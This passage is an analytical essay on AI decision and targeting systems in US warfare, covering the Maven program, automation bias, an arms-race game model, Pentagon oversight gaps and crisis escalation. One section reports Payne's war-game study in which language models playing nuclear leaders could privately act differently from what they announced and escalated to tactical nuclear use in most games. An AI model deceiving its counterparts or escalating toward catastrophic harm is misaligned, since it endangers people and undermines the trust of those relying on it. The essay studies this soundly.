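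On this evidence, old data and a failure to check it are the most likely causes. AI may have contributed by passing on the wrong label and a high priority for the target, but nobody has shown this publicly. Haste may also have contributed, since three people who know the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received a fresh review, given the speed and scale of the campaign. But the United States chose when to start the war, and no Iranian move forced anyone to approve that target before checking it.

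The Pentagon had also weakened its safeguards. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a program for reducing civilian harm. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for the same purpose shrank from ten people to one. These cuts could have led to more mistakes with or without Maven.

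AI might have prevented the strike if someone had used it to compare the database with the 2019 note or with newer satellite images. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. But there is little evidence so far that AI targeting protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased after the military introduced Maven's models there in December 2017. The timing alone cannot show that Maven caused the increase, but it doesn't support the hope that AI would reduce the harm.

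### What the tempo achieved

Nine months after the opening strikes, the United States had not won. O'Connor writes that Khamenei's son now leads Iran, which continues to attack US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risk sailing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

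US forces made decisions faster than Iran and hit more than 13,000 targets in the war, but the United States still did not get the political result it wanted. That is a serious problem for the claim that faster decisions win wars, though less of one for the narrower claim that they help win battles. The result does not show that speed was useless, because no targeting system can make a government surrender, and without Maven US forces might have lost more people or done less damage to Iran's defenses.

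### Understanding before speed

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that people who use Boyd's OODA loop to justify speed have misread it. In Boyd's fuller account, orientation follows observation but also shapes what a person notices. A staff that thinks a school is a naval building may still see a naval building in new pictures of it, and a faster loop would only lead them to strike it sooner.

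In November 2026, White (2026), deputy director of a strategy center at the US Army War College, warned that AI is turning the loop into a straight line that White calls "predict-act". The software forecasts what the enemy will do, gives the forecast a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a threshold that a person set earlier. It can do this without understanding why the enemy behaves that way, so it cannot detect when the reasons have changed.

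Boyd also wanted to confuse the enemy, which a force can do without speeding up. Defenders of AI can reply that it helps with this too, and that software that combines many reports gives people a better basis for orientation. Establishing what Boyd meant also settles little. Johnson acknowledges that some scholars find the loop of little use beyond air combat. If they are right, even a faithful reading of it may not help a general much.

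### Prediction and judgment

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), base a different objection on economics. They treat AI as a technology for prediction, which they define as filling in missing information from data. When prediction gets cheaper, good data and judgment become more valuable because prediction depends on them. Judgment here means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work where the data are good and the goals are clear, as in much routine administration. War often lacks both, and an enemy will deliberately attack them.

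A 2019 strike in Syria shows the difference. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Shabibi writes, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, about 300 meters from the compound. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If it is true, the commander misjudged who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

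Johnson goes further than Goldfarb and Lindsay, arguing that AI cannot effectively or reliably complement people in understanding the strategic environment for command decisions. The DASH results make it hard to extend that view to tactical planning, where the tools did help. They do not refute Johnson on strategy, because the organizers had supplied the goals and data in advance.

### Deference to the machine

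Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Kane and Chaudhry think generative models make it worse because their output is fluent and includes precise coordinates and priorities. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who worries that human approval could become a "mere formality".

A heavy workload would encourage people to accept the machines' output without checking it. If 20 people had to review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, each would have about 14 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets, each would have less than 3 minutes. In DASH 3, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was skeptical at first, described some of the machines' plans as "about 80% solutions" and said that they increased her trust. Such trust is dangerous unless people have time to find and fix the other 20 percent.

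People make similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to pick a target in Belgrade, and military planners assumed the agency had verified it. The resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members under pressure believed it was diving toward them, so trusting the computers more might have prevented the deaths.

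Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever gave it. As a remedy, White proposes making staffs reconstruct the reasoning behind machine-made plans by hand, at random intervals. This would probably work, but it would use some of the time the machines saved.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

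A force that depends on a network can lose its advantage when the enemy jams the network, feeds it false data or stays off it. US Joint Forces Command encountered this problem in Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game costing about $250 million that combined simulation with live exercises. The American side, Blue, had extensive databases and a shared picture of the battlefield, which were supposed to give it information superiority over a Persian Gulf state called Red.

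Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. When Blue attacked Red's communications, Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft with light signals instead of radio, so that Blue had little to intercept. Blue then demanded Red's surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats that sank 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

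The organizers put the ships back and continued, partly because real troops were waiting for the live part of the exercise. They also restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper stepped down as its commander. Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report that the restrictions had scripted the ending.

One run of a simulation cannot prove much, but Blue's defeat is a good counterexample to the idea that better information brings better decisions. Blue knew a great deal about Red but did not expect it to attack first. The game is weaker evidence against the value of speed, because Red acted before Blue despite having slower communications. Red's advantage was correctly guessing what Blue would do next.

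AI might not have saved Blue. White points out that models trained on past events cannot recognize unprecedented ones, and that an enemy can plant false signals to provoke a predictable response. But AI can make a force less dependent on its network. In Ukraine, small attack drones use onboard AI to complete their final approach after jamming has cut off the operator.

### When slowness costs lives

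The strongest case for speed is in missile defense. A ship has one minute to respond to a missile that appears on radar 60 kilometers away and travels one kilometer per second. If the crew spent 19 minutes on a plan, the missile would hit before they finished. Automated defenses such as the Navy's Aegis and Phalanx systems and Israel's Iron Dome exist for this reason, and White counts them among the systems that already predict and act without waiting for a person. A slow headquarters also endangers soldiers under fire who are waiting for air support.

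AI can also give commanders more time to think. Suppose a commander has 20 minutes to choose a plan. If the staff needs 19 minutes to write one, the commander has one minute to consider it, whereas if a machine writes several in 2 minutes, the commander has 18 minutes to consider them. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, expected AI to free people for "the human aspects of warfare" in this way.

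Commanders choose how to use the time that faster decisions save, and they can easily use it to strike more targets. Feldstein thinks militaries currently deploy AI systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. White proposes that commanders decide beforehand how much certainty to require in each kind of situation. The threshold could be low when a ship is defending itself against missiles, and close to certainty in an ambiguous crisis where a mistaken shot could start a war.

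## Whether the pursuit of dominance fuels an arms race

If the United States learns to decide faster than its rivals, the rivals have a reason to speed up too. Critics of American strategy fear an arms race that would leave every side less safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. The United States seeks lasting superiority over every rival and treats AI as a race.
2. Rivals see this as a threat and respond.
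3. The resulting haste weakens testing and oversight.
4. Shorter decision times make crises harder to control.

Without a response from rivals, American haste might still be unwise, but there would be no race.

### Words and budgets

American officials describe AI as a race. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, quotes the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which described the country as being in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Lawfare quotes Hegseth making a similar statement.

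Defenders of the policy can answer that Washington wants AI to deter wars, and that deterrence threatens only countries that plan to attack. This may not reassure a rival, because a force that can defeat any adversary in defense can usually also attack. Klare sees more caution since June, when the White House set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before their release, but the same directives still call for faster adoption.

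AI ranks lower in Pentagon budgets than in leaders' speeches. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI took up about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre said that leaders call AI their top priority, but their actual top priority is the Joint Strike Fighter. The 2027 figures partly support this. According to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, the Senate's draft bill has $14 billion for that aircraft, about six times what the department requested for Maven and a related system. Maven is only one AI program, though, and the department requested far more for drones.

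### The security dilemma

Rivals may be expected to respond because of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself "decrease the security of others", who may then respond in kind. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Decision software is hard to classify as either, because a program that finds missile launchers can help to stop an attack or to plan one.

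*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) adds a qualification from another political scientist, Charles Glaser. Making a rival less secure isn't always a mistake, since it may deter the rival from attacking, but it is a mistake when the rival's reaction leaves both sides worse off. In the First World War, for example, Germany developed chemical weapons partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much.

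In an AI arms race, a country might hand decisions to machines only because the other side has done so. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

### China's response

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expects a shift to what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI and related technologies shape fighting at every level. In its 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and accused the United States of having "provoked and intensified competition among major countries".

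The Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese military power describes a newer concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which the PLA began discussing in 2021. A network using big data and AI would find weak points in the American operational system, and forces from several domains would then strike them together. The concept resembles JADC2, which the Pentagon was already developing, and it targets the kind of network that JADC2 is supposed to create. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese planners respond to American capabilities, but weaker evidence that they respond to American slogans.

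China also wants to be able to take Taiwan, and to defeat American forces if they intervene. It would want faster targeting for both purposes even if American officials had never spoken of dominance. The United States describes itself as responding to others. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies higher spending by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Both governments can be sincere about this, because in a security dilemma each side sees its own program as a response to the other's.

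A race in military decision systems also differs from a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it into doing so. If they are right, American restraint could do more to prevent that race than one in targeting software, which both militaries are already building.

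### A game of racing and restraint

A simple game shows when two states will race even though both would prefer not to. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint, which means testing thoroughly and leaving time for human checks, and racing, which means fielding the fastest systems they can. In each cell, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China.

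| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given each 3. A promise of restraint does not help, because each side gains by breaking it.

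Now suppose that racing while the other side holds back is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the lead is brief or the untested systems often fail. Each side then does best by matching the other, since restraint is worth more than racing if the other side holds back (3 rather than 2.5) but less if it races (1 rather than 2). The result depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds.

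Inspections or good intelligence could lower that threshold. If a state could detect a rival's racing in time to catch up, being left behind might harm it less. Raising the payoff for being left behind from 1 to 1.5 cuts the required confidence from two-thirds to one-half.

The outcome depends on how much each side values a lead, how much falling behind would hurt it, and how well it can observe the other. To avoid a race, both sides' payoffs have to change. If China still valued racing alone at 4, it would race whatever the United States did, and the best American reply would be to race as well. Official talk of an "enduring" advantage fits the first game better, while the Joint Chiefs' view in 2000 that such an advantage is "transitory" better fits the second.

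A rival's AI capabilities are hard to observe. Scharre told Rodriguez that a country can count a rival's ships and aircraft, but it has no easy way to learn whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting.

### Testing and oversight

The Pentagon's oversight of AI is thin. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how the department carries out its policy on responsible AI use. As of February, military components had reported 378 uses of AI, while the office in charge had filled only three of its ten posts.

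According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the GAO also found that the council that coordinates responsible AI use did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In that time, officials from four components ran into problems that they thought collaboration would have helped with. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. The GAO also asked ten components about one AI use each, which is too few cases to represent the whole department. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's principles, and that three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs.

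This is good evidence of weak oversight, but it does little to show that a race caused it. The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth's January memorandum, and officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. They expected to leave the posts empty because the office was restructuring. The department has accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem.

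Haste can also be dangerous without a foreign rival. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic hazard. In April 2000, that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre quotes the program's manager admitting that meeting "a funding deadline" had mattered more than finishing the tests.

Supporters of faster adoption can point to the June memorandum, which requires testing and validation, and to the danger of leaving troops with worse tools. Scharre, who worries about unsafe AI, also thinks the US military is five years or more behind the frontier in adopting AI. Some of that delay surely comes from paperwork that protects nobody. But cutting paperwork does not justify leaving oversight posts empty, since the GAO notes that the department created its responsible-use policy partly to speed adoption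 by giving users confidence in the systems. Haste driven by rivalry probably makes testing worse, but the GAO's findings do not establish this.

### Crises at machine speed

In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, so he did not report an attack. A system that launched a counterattack automatically would have left no time for that reasoning.

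Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, explained the danger for autonomous weapons generally in *When Speed Kills* (2019). A government that fears losing a war within hours has a reason to strike first, or to hand more decisions to machines so that it can respond in time. Because a weapon's autonomy depends largely on its software, outsiders cannot easily judge it and may assume the worst. Horowitz's argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that militaries have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

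*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game run by RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US military. Human players worked through a future crisis in the Pacific in which both sides had autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. This was a single exploratory game, and without a second group playing the same crisis with slower systems, RAND could not tell how much of the escalation was due to speed.

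The most detailed recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had no human players. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The program occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and told only the model whose action it had replaced.

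At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It lost every game without a deadline and won 75 percent of the games with one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which has a maximum of 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. It reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident made its action more escalatory than the one it had chosen.

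The rules explain some of this, because they rewarded a side with territory for escalating further than its opponent. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the deadlines' effect is hard to isolate because they came with particular scenarios. The deadlines limited the number of turns rather than the time for each decision. The experiment therefore shows how these models behaved when they were running out of chances to win, but reveals little about the effect of deciding faster. Militaries might not give such models authority over nuclear weapons, and all three models now have successors.

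In one game, by contrast, GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, and neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing ground. So two cautious players can avoid escalating even when the rules favor it.

Better information can calm a crisis. With more reliable sensors, Petrov would not have had to guess whether the warning was real. Scharre points out that American satellites and intelligence revealed Russia's preparations before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that AI could make it harder to mass forces for a surprise attack. Russia invaded anyway, even without the advantage of surprise. Transparency should help most when one side wrongly fears an attack, and then only if leaders have time to look at the evidence. AI that improves sensors is therefore less worrying in a crisis than AI that leaves people less time to act.

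Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when computerized trading makes prices move too fast. Regulators can impose this on every trader, but no authority can impose a similar halt on two armies, so their governments would have to agree on limits themselves.

### Whether the spending amounts to an arms race

In 2021 Scharre argued that military AI did not meet the scholarly definition of an arms race. Under the definition he used, which Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other and not for domestic reasons. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the US defense budget for 2020, or 0.7 percent of the total.

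Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received the year before. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the money covers all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so much of it is neither new nor for AI. Even if all of it were for AI, it would be less than 4 percent of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon requested for 2027.

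Congress is also unlikely to provide that total. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of it depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that this $350 billion included most of the drone money. Beinart (2026, *Coons*) reported in November that Senator Chris Coons said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and the final figure would probably be closer to $1 trillion.

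Bloomberg Government's figures imply a total of about $1.06 trillion for 2026, about 18 percent more than the roughly $890 billion in 2025. That increase is well above Wallace's threshold, even after inflation. But if the 2027 total is between $1 trillion and $1.1 trillion, growth over the two years will average 6 to 11 percent a year before inflation, and probably less than 10 percent after it.

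China's official defense budget grew by about 7 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. The Pentagon believes China spends far more than it admits, but a higher level of spending does not by itself mean faster growth. Some of the American increase also has little to do with China. The Senate committee cites the munitions shortage that the year's military operations exposed, and its bill includes $47.2 billion for additional munitions.

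Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds for AI, though the 2026 jump makes it less certain for American defense spending as a whole. The definition leaves out much of what worries the critics, because two militaries could hand more and more decisions to software without spending much. Scharre himself warns of an "arms race in speed". In the numerical game, too, the harm comes from giving up time and testing, regardless of spending.

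### The wording and the rivalry

In the first version of the game, China would respond the same way if American strategy promised "adequate defense" instead of dominance, because each side races whatever it expects the other to do. The wording can matter in the second version, where a state holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. A dominance strategy might lower China's estimate of the chance of American restraint from 70 percent to 60, below the two-thirds threshold, and start a race that neither side wanted.

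The timing suggests that the rivalry matters more than the stated goal of dominance. China published its national plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, and the PLA was discussing Multi-Domain Precision Warfare in 2021, years before Hegseth made "Military AI Dominance" a goal. After American joint doctrine softened "dominance" to "superiority" in the 2000s, China's official defense budget kept growing by more than 10 percent in most years until 2015. The change in wording was small and American power remained much the same, so this shows only that softer language did little by itself.

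Chinese planning documents would be better evidence. Quotations from American strategy papers to justify new programs would suggest that the wording contributed more to the arms race, while references to JADC2, budgets or American forces near Taiwan would suggest that the rivalry itself did. Public Chinese statements are less useful, because Beijing can quote an American slogan to justify something it had already decided to do.

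It would be hard to tell whether a change in Chinese programs after January 2026 was a response to the language of Hegseth's memorandum. The Iran war began seven weeks after the memorandum, and seeing US forces strike about 1,000 targets in a day gave Chinese planners a stronger reason to hurry than anything in the text. The effect of the language would be easier to isolate if the United States changed it without changing its forces, or accepted verifiable limits on its forces while keeping the language.
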